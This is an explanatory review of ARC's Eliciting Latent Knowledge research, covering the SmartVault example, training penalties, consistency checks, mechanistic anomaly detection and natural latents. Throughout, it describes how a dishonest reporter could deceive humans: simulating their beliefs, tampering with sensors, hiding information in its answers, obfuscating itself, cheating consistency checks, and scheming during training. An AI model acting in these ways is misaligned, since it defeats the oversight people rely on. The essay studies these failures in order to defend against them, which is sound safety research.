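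But the simulator's description depends on the size of the human's model, so it stays the same length when the predictor grows, while the translator's description can grow with the predictor, with no obvious upper limit. For example, a reporter may have to say how many people are in a room. The definition of a person can be fairly short if the predictor represents solid objects, but it may get longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world's complexity is limited, but they expect other mismatches between models to have the same effect.

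In the small vault, the simulator is already simpler. When it returns the most likely values, its procedure reduces to D = c, T = 0, C = c. The translator has to test whether x lies inside the vault and also read k. The human's inference has such a simple result here that the reporter doesn't need to store the human's model.

A penalty on running time looks more promising. Even for a single question, the simulator has to run inference through the human's model, while the translator looks up an answer. With a large enough predictor, looking up an answer also takes a lot of computation, since almost any question may involve a great many of, say, 10¹³ variables. However, the translator can reuse the difficult inference the predictor has already done in its own model, and this advantage could grow as the AI does.

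Whether a penalty on computation favors the translator depends on the training questions. If they require only easy inference in the human's model, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and the translator needs more once the predictor is large enough. Some questions require inference that isn't feasible, such as working out the content of a well-encrypted message without the key, but the predictor can't read the message either, so these questions don't favor the translator. Training would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from a representation of what happened. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to produce enough of these questions, but they can't rule out that it's possible, and they find this penalty much more promising than the one on complexity.

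### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the claim about growing costs precise with an example in the Game of Life. Each cell on the grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor uses these rules to model every cell. It starts with a probability for each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. People see only the total number of live cells in each large area. They infer objects from how these totals change. An "A" has four live cells and stays still, and a "D" has five and moves diagonally. People label anything they cannot identify "active" or "stable". Their laws concern only objects. When two objects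 collide, they become active, and an active region emits a D on 2 per cent of steps.

Now someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator answers as follows:

1. Look up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object.
2. In each history that the predictor still considers possible, check whether that pattern is at that place at that time.
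3. Add up the probabilities of the histories in which it is.

The human simulator takes a different route:

1. For each of the predictor's histories, work out the cell counts that people would see.
2. Keep only those histories of objects in the human's model that would produce the same counts, and rescale their probabilities.
3. Add up the probabilities of those that have the object at that place and time, and average the result over the predictor's histories.

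The translator has to store the position of every cell in an object, so its description grows in proportion to the object's size. The simulator stores how the object behaves, and a law such as "moves two cells at a time in a straight line" is just as short for a million cells as for 13. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect the simulator's description to grow more slowly than the number of cells, and to be the shorter of the two beyond some size. They make a similar argument about running time. The translator has to match every cell in the pattern, while the simulator compares counts, which they assume become coarser as objects grow.

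This depends on what the objects are like. A huge pattern that repeats a small one has a short description, which the translator could store instead of the whole pattern. The example shows that translation can incur a larger penalty than simulation, which is enough for ARC's purpose of finding a possible case where the penalty fails. It doesn't show how common such cases are.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021) gives an earlier version of the example that includes a deception. People have a camera with a million pixels, each giving the number of live cells in a 10⁷ by 10⁷ square. They distinguish still life, which never changes, from "soup", which changes unpredictably. They surround something valuable with thick walls of still life to protect it. An attacker then turns part of a wall into soup that keeps its cell counts constant. The simulator reports an intact wall,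 while the translator reports soup.

In this case the translator may be simpler to define than the simulator but require more computation. Its definition of still life is very short, requiring only that no cell changes. But confirming that one square is still can mean checking 10¹⁴ cells, whereas the simulator reads a count that the predictor has already computed.

### Charging for what the reporter reads

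The predictor needed a lot of computation to produce that count, and a penalty on the reporter could include it. A predictor normally computes the predicted footage last, because its task is then complete, so the diamond's location should come earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind every variable it reads. The penalty also includes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's computation without penalty.

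In their example, a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage to find out whether people will notice. In the small vault, if each variable takes one unit of computation, the translator needs one unit to answer the question about the diamond because it reads only x. The simulator needs three because it reads c, which depends on x and k.

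The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. An honest reporter has to wait to learn whether the theft happens, but a dishonest one can stop as soon as it finds that *either* the diamond will be there *or* people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty can select it.

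In the small vault, a reporter could save computation by checking k first, answering "the diamond is there" if a screen is up, and looking up x only if there is no screen. It is wrong only when a screen is up and the diamond is gone. People also get those days wrong, so a training set of correct human answers leaves them out. A screen is up on about 0.5 per cent of the remaining days. The reporter computes k every day and skips x on that 0.5 per cent, so it uses less computation than the translator if x takes more than about 200 times as much as k. That seems possible if finding the diamond means simulating an entire robbery.

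Several entries in ARC's contest tried to limit what the reporter can read in other ways. They penalised the number of variables it uses, or penalised it if a second model could reconstruct the footage from them. The Alignment Research Center has an answer to each version:

- If the reporter chooses its variables case by case, it can take the same shortcut as before, because a few variables may settle what people will believe before they settle what is true.
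- If each question has a fixed set of variables, an honest reporter may fail as well, for the same reason that local reporters may not exist: the predictor may have no fixed place for each fact.
- If the reporter gets a random selection, the simulator may need so few variables that almost any selection large enough for translation is also large enough for simulation.

Another suggestion was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. The most compact method may be to work out the human's probabilities for the answers and encode a choice among them. In that case, the compressor would simulate the human's inference. ARC is unsure whether a compressor could do this with a reasonable amount of computation, and expects that in practice it would translate some things and simulate others.

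### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might determine whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so its answers would stop making sense if someone rearranged the predictor. A simulator works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers.

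There is a reason for this beyond wanting to exclude the simulator. Someone who knows the human's model and how to translate the predictor into it already knows a great deal about the predictor. The translator's parameters could therefore also help specify the predictor, so the predictor and translator together might need fewer parameters than the predictor and simulator.

But a simulator can also be built to fit only one predictor. It stores a description of that predictor, checks a random part of the predictor against it before each answer, and gives a nonsense answer if the two don't match. The check takes little time, so the only significant addition is the stored description, which is short if the predictor is simple to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe. A model of low-level physics may have a variable for every atom, but the same few laws apply to all of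 them. However, the predictor also has to include information about what rooms and people are usually like, which is far from simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, though they consider the question unsettled.

Contest entrants proposed penalising reporters that would be easy to modify into ones that work with many predictors, or easy to turn into models of human behaviour. ARC's counterexample is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but is useless for building anything else. If a simulator needs far fewer resources than a translator, it may still need fewer after being obfuscated.

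### Rewarding answers that vary with the hidden state

Some contest entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state, because a simple human simulator uses only the observations.

The sampling simulator from the small vault also earns this reward, because it uses the internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a random choice. When the camera shows a diamond, it reports the diamond missing about one time in a hundred, as often as the translator does, but its reports are unrelated to whether the diamond was stolen.

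A stricter version rewards the reporter only for variation that helps a second AI reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers. The second AI may find an arbitrary seed too hard to decode. However, a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC accepts that designers could block these simple codes by restricting the form of the answers and checking that they are consistent. But wherever tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle many details, including whether anyone has tampered, and a reporter could encode information in its answers about any of them.

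The predictor could also rely on the answers for its own work, by passing its translated state to an AI that reasons within the human's model and using what comes back. Simulated answers would be useless here, because the predictor would already have done all the work needed to produce them. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that describes an imaginary room where the output of a computer in the corner determines what happens next. The other AI then runs whatever calculation the predictor needs, even though the description has almost nothing to do with the real room.

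Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021) considers a related idea, continuity, using the example of a hacked camera that shows a cat in an empty room. The state with a perfect hack is close to states in which the hack is slightly imperfect and people notice it. The correct map keeps these states close together, while the map that goes through the observations sends the perfect hack to "there is a cat" and the nearby states somewhere quite different.

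Sam Marks's contest entry applied this to a thief who puts up a screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter. Suppose that on the tenth attempt, at about two-thousandths of a second, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, but the simulator's switch from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on such jumps would favour the translator if the predictor's internal states were close together whenever the situations they represent were similar, but they may not be. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the facts, and the translator's answers then have to jump too.

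### Letting honest answers pay for themselves

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had tried to remove the simulator's advantage of needing less information to specify. The proposal concerns an AI that must predict people anyway, and can therefore answer questions with little additional information by predicting what a person would say. Honest answers require additional information to translate the AI's model into natural language. But this translation contains much of the same information about language as a model of the people who speak it, so an AI that already has the translation should need less additional information to specify the people.

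In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes N bits, about a trillion. Honest answering takes 10,000 more, and predicting human answers takes 1,000. A plain preference for simplicity selects prediction. Christiano's alternative builds the model in two stages. The first contains both methods of answering, at 11,000 bits, and the parts of the world model that do not describe people. The second fills in the people, subject to the condition that the two methods agree on a set of questions. If only one candidate in 2ᵏ meets a condition, imposing it saves k bits. If a random model of a person has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of using language correctly, the total is

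N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 bits.

Honest answering saves as much complexity as it adds, but this only makes it equal to predicting a human's answers. To give honest answering the advantage, Christiano wanted to add questions that people ordinarily get wrong and a more careful procedure gets right.

Evan Hubinger worked on the idea with Christiano and described many problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The worst ones arise because a dishonest model can save bits with a condition of its own. That condition might require the world model to predict one half of every training example from the other half. It is short, but it may be strict enough to determine most of the world model, including how people use language. The honest model's condition would then save few additional bits.

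Hubinger repairs this by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition contains no information about the training set. But people don't understand every possible question, so the condition has to exempt those they can't answer. This creates a loophole Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains": if the modelled people understand nothing, every question is exempt. Such people would not fit the training data, but the saving depends on how rare it is for a model of a person to meet the condition, so it disappears when a very simple model can meet it. Hubinger considers this basically fatal to the repaired version, unless someone can define a set of basic questions without referring to the human model.

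Other problems look easier to fix:

| Problem | How it reduces the saving | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the model | Specifying which parts belong to which stage also takes bits | A network that can grow, with a penalty proportional to its size |
| Overlapping conditions | A dishonest model can require its world model to be logically consistent; an honest one can too, but the savings may overlap | Several rounds of conditions, one after another |
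| Avoided events | The modelled people never do something that is hard to predict, such as choosing to live for a million years, so agreement becomes easier | A different sampling procedure that doubles the cost of this trick |
| Testing for understanding | The test of which questions people should understand takes bits | A simple test, which Hubinger thinks probably exists |

Even if all the repairs worked, they might not help with the SmartVault, where the simulator needs only the human's world model and the honest alternative has to specify the map τ. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano argues that the human's model may take little information to specify once the AI's model is known, because people could have found it by looking for a simple model that predicts well. A random map isn't especially likely to produce such a model, so specifying τ may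 take more information than it saves in specifying the human's model. Christiano is not very confident in this argument and suggests testing it on specific examples.

### Training a sequence of reporters

If translation is simplest for small predictors, one could start with a small predictor and strengthen it in small steps, producing a series of predictors M₁, M₂, … with their own reporters R₁, R₂, …. The penalty would then apply to the *difference* between each reporter and the next. The first reporter would be a translator, the simplest option at that size. Updating it slightly at each step should take less new description than replacing it with a simulator, which requires at least some fixed amount. ARC notes that this resembles a common view among machine learning researchers, who expect a system that learns honesty early in training to remain honest.

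The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking gliders, then start tracking cells as well and average the two predictions. The cell-based method can start with a very small weight, so the predictor changes gradually, but the translator has to change abruptly because it needs a complete translation for cells as soon as that method matters at all. If a simulator for the new method has a shorter description than the translation, the penalty selects the simulator. The resulting reporter translates what the predictor represents as gliders and simulates the human for what the predictor represents as cells.

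One reply is that a good predictor might develop its own way of converting gliders into cells, which the reporter could reuse. ARC answers that the predictor may gain more by improving the cell-based method until it replaces the glider-based one. This answer adds another pessimistic assumption to a case that already assumes translation is more complex than either method of prediction.

### Where translation may still be cheaper

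Some existing systems may be easy to translate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites 2022 work by Burns and colleagues, which recovered truth-related information from directions in a language model's internal activations without labels for its internal states. Reading a direction takes only a weighted sum of activations, which is about as little computation as a reporter can use. But a direction that matches the truth on ordinary statements could instead represent what people would judge to be true.

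Penalties on running time may be useful even when they select the wrong reporter. The reporter that checks for a screen before looking for the diamond still contains the correct rule for finding the diamond. If people knew which shortcuts a reporter was using, they could remove them and keep the translator. Christiano and colleagues hope that people, with AI help, can learn the shortcuts and the translation together in a form they can use. They put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work at less than 50 per cent.

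If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject any action for which even one of them reported tampering. Simulators usually fail by reporting that all is well, so a single alarm deserves attention even if every other reporter raises none. The method would fail if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. It also needs at least one reporter that reports the tampering, and no known penalty guarantees one when simulation is much easier than translation.

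## Asking why the answers fit what humans believe

People can't check every answer a reporter gives, but they know roughly how the answers should fit together. For instance, a diamond is usually where it was a minute ago. Training could penalise a reporter for breaking such rules, even in scenes that nobody can judge. However, a simple penalty favours the human simulator, because its answers come from inference in the human's model, while the direct translator may report events that are very improbable under that model.

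Several proposals have this problem. Christiano and colleagues find it in bisimulation, an older proposal that, like Viteri's, looks for a map that preserves how one state leads to the next. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed rewarding answers that help people predict future footage. ARC replies that simulated answers would help more, because the simulator already has the AI's predictions and describes a world that would produce them under the laws as the human understands them. Other entrants wanted to train many reporters and keep those that agree, but if training tends to produce simulators, most of the reporters that agree will be simulators.

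### Comparing answers across scenes

A more demanding check compares answers across scenes. In Sam Marks's example of a thief with an ever-faster screen, people could look for pairs of scenes with almost the same actions and footage, and notice that the reporter stops mentioning the theft once the screen is too fast to see.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A verifier with little computing power can confirm far more by questioning two powerful provers that can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two can't easily keep false answers consistent. Similarly, a reporter that doesn't know which other scenes people will compare might have to consider a huge number of them to keep its answers consistent, and answering honestly might then take less computation.

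The rules could be conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a block is in a certain place given that it was there a moment ago. People's probability estimates are often wrong, so weaker rules may be safer, such as that one event makes another more likely, that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, or that two things are nearly independent once a third is known. But rules loose enough to allow for every human error may not constrain the reporter at all. ARC has no general method for choosing the rules.

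### Tampering and safety as competing explanations

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a pattern that would expose a simulator. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences have a harmless-looking property X, such as reading the same place in memory over and over. Such repeated reading can corrupt nearby memory, a first step towards corrupting the camera.

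The AI's model includes this mechanism and puts the probability of tampering given X at 49 per cent. The human may notice X but sees no significance in it, and leaves the probability at 1 per cent. Both models give the vault a 1 per cent chance of really defending the diamond. Write T for tampering, D for a diamond that is really safe and C for a diamond that looks safe, which happens if D = 1 or T = 1. If D and T are independent, the two models give

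human: P(C = 1 | X) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

AI: P(C = 1 | X) = 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.4951.

So X makes the diamond look safe about 25 times as often as people expect. They can infer that X helps the vault either defend the diamond or fake its presence, but they can't tell which.

The direct translator takes its answers from the AI's model, so it reports tampering in 49 per cent of scenes with X, a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and both in 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5 per cent. The simulator has only the footage. When the diamond looks safe, the human's model gives

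P(T = 1 | C = 1, X) = P(D = 1 | C = 1, X) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50

P(both | C = 1, X) = 0.0001 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.005.

The AI predicts that the diamond will look safe on camera in 49.51 per cent of scenes with X. A simulator that samples from the human's probabilities for such footage therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of scenes with X, a safe diamond in about 25 per cent, and both in about 0.25 per cent. ARC's report gives 0.5 per cent for "both", but that is the human's figure for only the scenes where the diamond looks safe. A footnote gets the 25 per cent for tampering by multiplying 50 per cent by the share of such scenes, and the figure for "both" should be multiplied by the same share.

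| Share of scenes with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Diamond really safe, no tampering | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

If the simulator's reports of tampering and safety were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of scenes. They occur together about 25 times less often because either one can explain the image, which makes the other less likely, as in the small vault. This effect would cancel out across all scenes if the diamond looked safe only as often as people expect. The simulator would then report tampering in 1 per cent of scenes, safety in 1 per cent and both in 0.01 per cent, as independence requires. The correlation is negative because the diamond looks safe more often than the human's model predicts. If it looked safe less often than predicted, the correlation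 would be positive.

The training procedure can therefore determine which correlation to penalise by running the predictor on many scenes and recording the reporter's answers about whether X, T, D and C hold in each. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations show how often the diamond looks safe given X, and so which correlation a simulator would produce.

A simple comparison with the human's beliefs favours the simulator over the translator. The total variation distance from what the human expects is 0.480 for the translator's answers and 0.475 for the simulator's. No reporter whose answers match the predicted footage can get closer than the simulator. The correlation check favours the translator because it tests for a by-product of human inference instead of counting how often the answers surprise people.

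Tampering and defence may not be independent. If the vault has the resources for only one, the translator never reports both, so its answers are negatively correlated too. The correlation coefficient is then about −0.10 for the translator and −0.33 for the simulator. The check still distinguishes the two maps, but people would have to know roughly how much correlation to expect. They would also have to notice X, which Christiano and colleagues say might take a lot of work.

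### What it takes to pass the check

A dishonest reporter can alter its answers to remove the suspicious correlation. It starts with the human's probabilities for the current scene. It then looks for a property X of the scene and two other variables whose simulated values would be correlated given X, and shifts its answers to offset that correlation without contradicting the footage. It repeats this until the penalties it avoids outweigh the penalty for departing from the answers people would give.

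In the example, the reporter could claim tampering in 28.9 per cent of scenes with X, a safe diamond in 28.9 per cent, and both in 8.4 per cent. Tampering and safety would then be independent, and the diamond would still look safe in 49.5 per cent of scenes. But the reporter would say the diamond is safe 29 times as often as it really is. It would also report both tampering and a safe diamond in 17 per cent of the scenes where the diamond looks safe, when people would expect 0.5 per cent. Its individual answers would therefore be less convincing, though none would contradict what people can see.

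Cheating also takes computation. Most of that computation uses only the human's model, so it is negligible if the predictor is large enough. But to know which way to shift its answers, the reporter has to find out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X. The obvious method is to run the whole predictor on several scenes with that property, which could take more computation than translating honestly.

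A model of intermediate size could avoid this much computation. If the human's model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the human's errors. The reporter could run it many times with much less computation than direct translation requires. Such a model may not exist for every predictor.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that every consistency check can be cheated, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. Usually several stories are consistent, and people choose between them partly by preferring simple models that have worked before. They call their argument "very far from watertight", though, and think that some check may still make honesty much easier. The cheat can look more consistent than the truth, because the human's model contains errors and the translator leaves them visible.

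Another idea is to specify only part of the reporter and use consistency to determine the rest. If the predictor reasons about quarks, a full definition of a diamond in its terms could be very long. The reporter might instead specify only that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then search for an arrangement that fits. The result would be tested against everything else that people know about diamonds. This could make translation much shorter to describe, but the search has to exclude functions that simulate the human, and ARC doesn't know whether any simple restriction does so.

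### Reasons for consistency

All these checks look at the answers. The approach that most interested ARC in 2021 was to examine why the answers are consistent.

People believe that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. A predictor that gets the footage right must contain something that corresponds to this regularity, and the direct translator's answers are consistent because they reveal it. The simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story that people would accept, and because the footage itself usually follows the patterns they expect. A reporter that found a clever way to pass the checks would be consistent because it reasons about training, and examining why its answers are consistent might reveal this.

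Christiano and colleagues think of a reason as a way to verify that the predictor and reporter are probably consistent. The least informative reason is "just because", which means running both on many scenes and seeing that the answers agree. A better reason would be shorter. For example, suppose one artificial neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a strong connection links them. That connection explains most of the regularity. For a complicated network, a reason might be a chain of many such local relationships.

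They suggest three ways to use reasons in training:

- Prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason. The translator's consistency may follow directly from local facts about the predictor. Explaining the simulator's takes two stages, because the predictor's structure first has to account for the patterns in the footage, and these then have to account for the simulator's answers.
- Prefer reasons that depend on the predictor more than on the reporter. This comes closest to the original intuition, but nobody has defined it.
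- Treat a reason as evidence that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches the right parts of their models.

For the last of these, training would compare the probability of finding the reason for a correct reporter with the probability for a random one. If the prior odds that a reporter is correct are one in a million, a reason ten million times more likely to be found for a correct reporter would raise them to ten to one. The simulator's consistency provides no such support, because its search procedure explains the consistency away, much as tampering explains away the sight of a diamond. The procedure adjusts the human's variables until they satisfy the human's expectations, so the simulator's answers would fit together whether or not they matched the right parts of the predictor.

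### Asking whether the camera shows a diamond for the usual reason

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was concentrating almost entirely on this approach. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by Christiano, turns it into a narrower problem. People collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. They find an explanation, called π, of why the predictor forecasts footage of the diamond staying there, and then check whether π still explains the forecast for each new scene.

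A detailed physical predictor might forecast a steady image of a diamond because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber made the fake reflect light in the same way. The explanation would change even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. The atoms normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, but the robber has caused an enormous disturbance and carefully reversed its visible effects.

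This method, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for unusual reasons behind a forecast, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The reasons for a normal forecast can be strange even when the scene looks ordinary, or normal when the scene is unusual. The method doesn't need a map from the AI's model to all the human's variables, or an account of what counts as a diamond. It could also catch the attack through a transistor fault that the human's model can't represent, as long as the fault played little part in the training scenes. However, it can only show whether the usual explanation applies.

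Real predictors will have many explanations for the same footage, and even careful training data may include a risk of tampering. Christiano addresses this by choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of the effect due to bad reasons. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the effect in training counts as plausibly good. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the footage in a new scene, the detector raises an alarm.

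In the small vault, the image shows a diamond on 50.5 per cent of ordinary days. This includes the 0.5 per cent of days when the diamond is gone and only the screen explains the image. The diamond's presence therefore explains about 99 per cent of the effect. With ε = 0.02, the diamond's presence is plausibly good by itself, and a day with a screen and no diamond sets off the alarm. With ε = 0.005, a plausibly good set has to include the screen too, so the detector misses the theft.

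Setting ε too high causes false alarms, because harmless but uncommon reasons also look suspect. Christiano imagines a predictor with a billion equally important reasons for objects to stay put. If ε is one in a billion, any one of those reasons looks as suspicious as tampering. The rules for how the detector may divide an explanation into reasons also matter. If it could sort individual scenes into good and bad without restriction, it could always find a plausibly good set to support either verdict.

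### When the right action is unusual

False alarms are more serious when an AI finds a new way to protect the diamond. If nobody attempted a robbery in the training scenes, the usual reason for seeing a diamond is that nobody tried to take it. When a clever defence stops a robbery, the diamond is still there for a different reason, and the detector may flag it as readily as tampering. Vaniver, commenting on the forum copy of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, argued that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

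Christiano's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond may be safe because nobody tried to steal it or because the defence worked, and in either case its being safe explains both the image and the weight on the plate. Tampering can produce both readings without the diamond being safe. The detector therefore looks for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings normally meet, and checks whether the readings agree in the new scene because of it.

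A plausibly good explanation must account for nearly all the agreement between the sensors in training, and for each reading separately in the new scene. Among these explanations, the detector looks for the one that accounts for the least agreement in the new scene. After a successful defence, any explanation of each reading has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. The diamond's safety also explains why the sensors agree, so the detector raises no alarm. After tampering, an explanation can account for each false reading without accounting for their agreement, so the detector raises an alarm.

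This approach resembles the causal tests on the small vault, but it identifies the diamond by its role in explaining the readings of two sensors instead of by the effects of interventions. Whether it works depends on how explanations divide into parts, and Christiano had mostly set the approach aside until that was clearer.

Researchers can test anomaly detection without first building an AI that is hard to translate. Christiano suggests a Game of Life grid with two sensors, where a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, always passes from one to the other in 200 steps during training. The detector would have to recognise when two separate gliders trigger the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to make systematic errors when a prompt contains a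 certain cue. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. These detectors used features of the models' processing rather than the full explanations that ARC wants, so the result counts against the available shortcuts more than against ARC's plan.

### What counts as an explanation

ARC's plan depends on finding the explanation π automatically. ARC calls π a heuristic explanation, meaning an argument that estimates a computation's behaviour from its structure and that further arguments can revise. It treats quantities as independent unless there is some reason to think otherwise. It doesn't have to be readable by a person or be a proof, which would be out of reach for most large networks.

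The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory. Each number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose a thousand of these values add up to 40. Ordinary sampling estimates the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes the other numbers resemble those in the sample. A heuristic estimate assumes the remaining values are independent and average zero, so it gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

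ARC now calls the second kind of estimate mechanistic. Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its assumptions are wrong, but it never relies on good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This matters if training has selected a network for looking good in tests. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some mechanistic estimate is always at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

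The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard this is for trained networks. It describes tiny networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with 10 parameters can do this for two numbers. ARC's researchers worked out where this network's output changes from one linear formula to another, and found that it fails only when the two numbers are almost equal. They calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

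ARC's researchers more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They identified what several of its neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but couldn't combine these findings into an estimate of its accuracy as good as one from sampling. Large language models have billions of parameters, and ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough even for this network.

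The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports mechanistic methods that beat sampling on very wide random networks but break down as the number of layers grows. The contest is for better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. ARC hopes to explain a random network first, then update the explanation at each step of training. It may be necessary to follow the training because obfuscation could hide the structure of a finished network.

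### Explanations first, anomalies later

ARC's recent work therefore mostly studies why networks succeed, which researchers must understand before they can detect when networks succeed for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and says it is mostly set aside for now. The author, a researcher at ARC, writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

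David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes another difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A search for explanations has limited capacity, which will naturally go to whatever makes the network perform well in training. But the network might also be scheming, behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The explanation has to capture the scheming, even though it contributes nothing to performance, without wasting capacity on countless other irrelevant details. In a 2026 comment on the post, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions than in 2025.

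*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), which announces Christiano's return as executive director, describes ARC's agenda as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

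Even a complete explanation of a network would not alone yield the direct translator. People could use the explanation to estimate the chance that investigating an incident would reveal something badly wrong. For the SmartVault, this estimate would expose a theft behind a screen, since an investigator would find the pedestal empty. But it would miss a theft that also fooled the investigator, because what an investigator finds is still an observation. Christiano says that to catch such a theft, training would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, as anomaly detection was meant to do. ARC has spent little time on this recently because Christiano expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

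## Relying on variables that every good model must contain

Every approach so far assumes that the AI's model contains something a direct translator could read. Christiano and colleagues based this assumption only on the intuition that both models correspond to the same reality. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that some human latent variables can be recovered from any model that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the observations are related, even if its own variables are very different.

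Wentworth and Lorell start from the idea that minds seem to converge on similar concepts. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must already have singled out most of the things the word could refer to. Neural networks contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret, and engineers can graft parts of one network onto another. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions such a match is guaranteed.

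### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two stretches of video or two regions of a gas. Each model has its own latent variables, and the theory relies on two properties that a latent can have.

- **Mediation.** A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one set from the other.
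- **Redundancy.** A latent is redundant if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone determines it too. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph, since any small patch of the frame reveals it.

A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is one example. We can measure the same temperature in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules move in one chunk doesn't help us predict how they move in a distant one.

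### The two theorems

The first theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them. Then there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Given Λ, the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Λ therefore determines Λ′.

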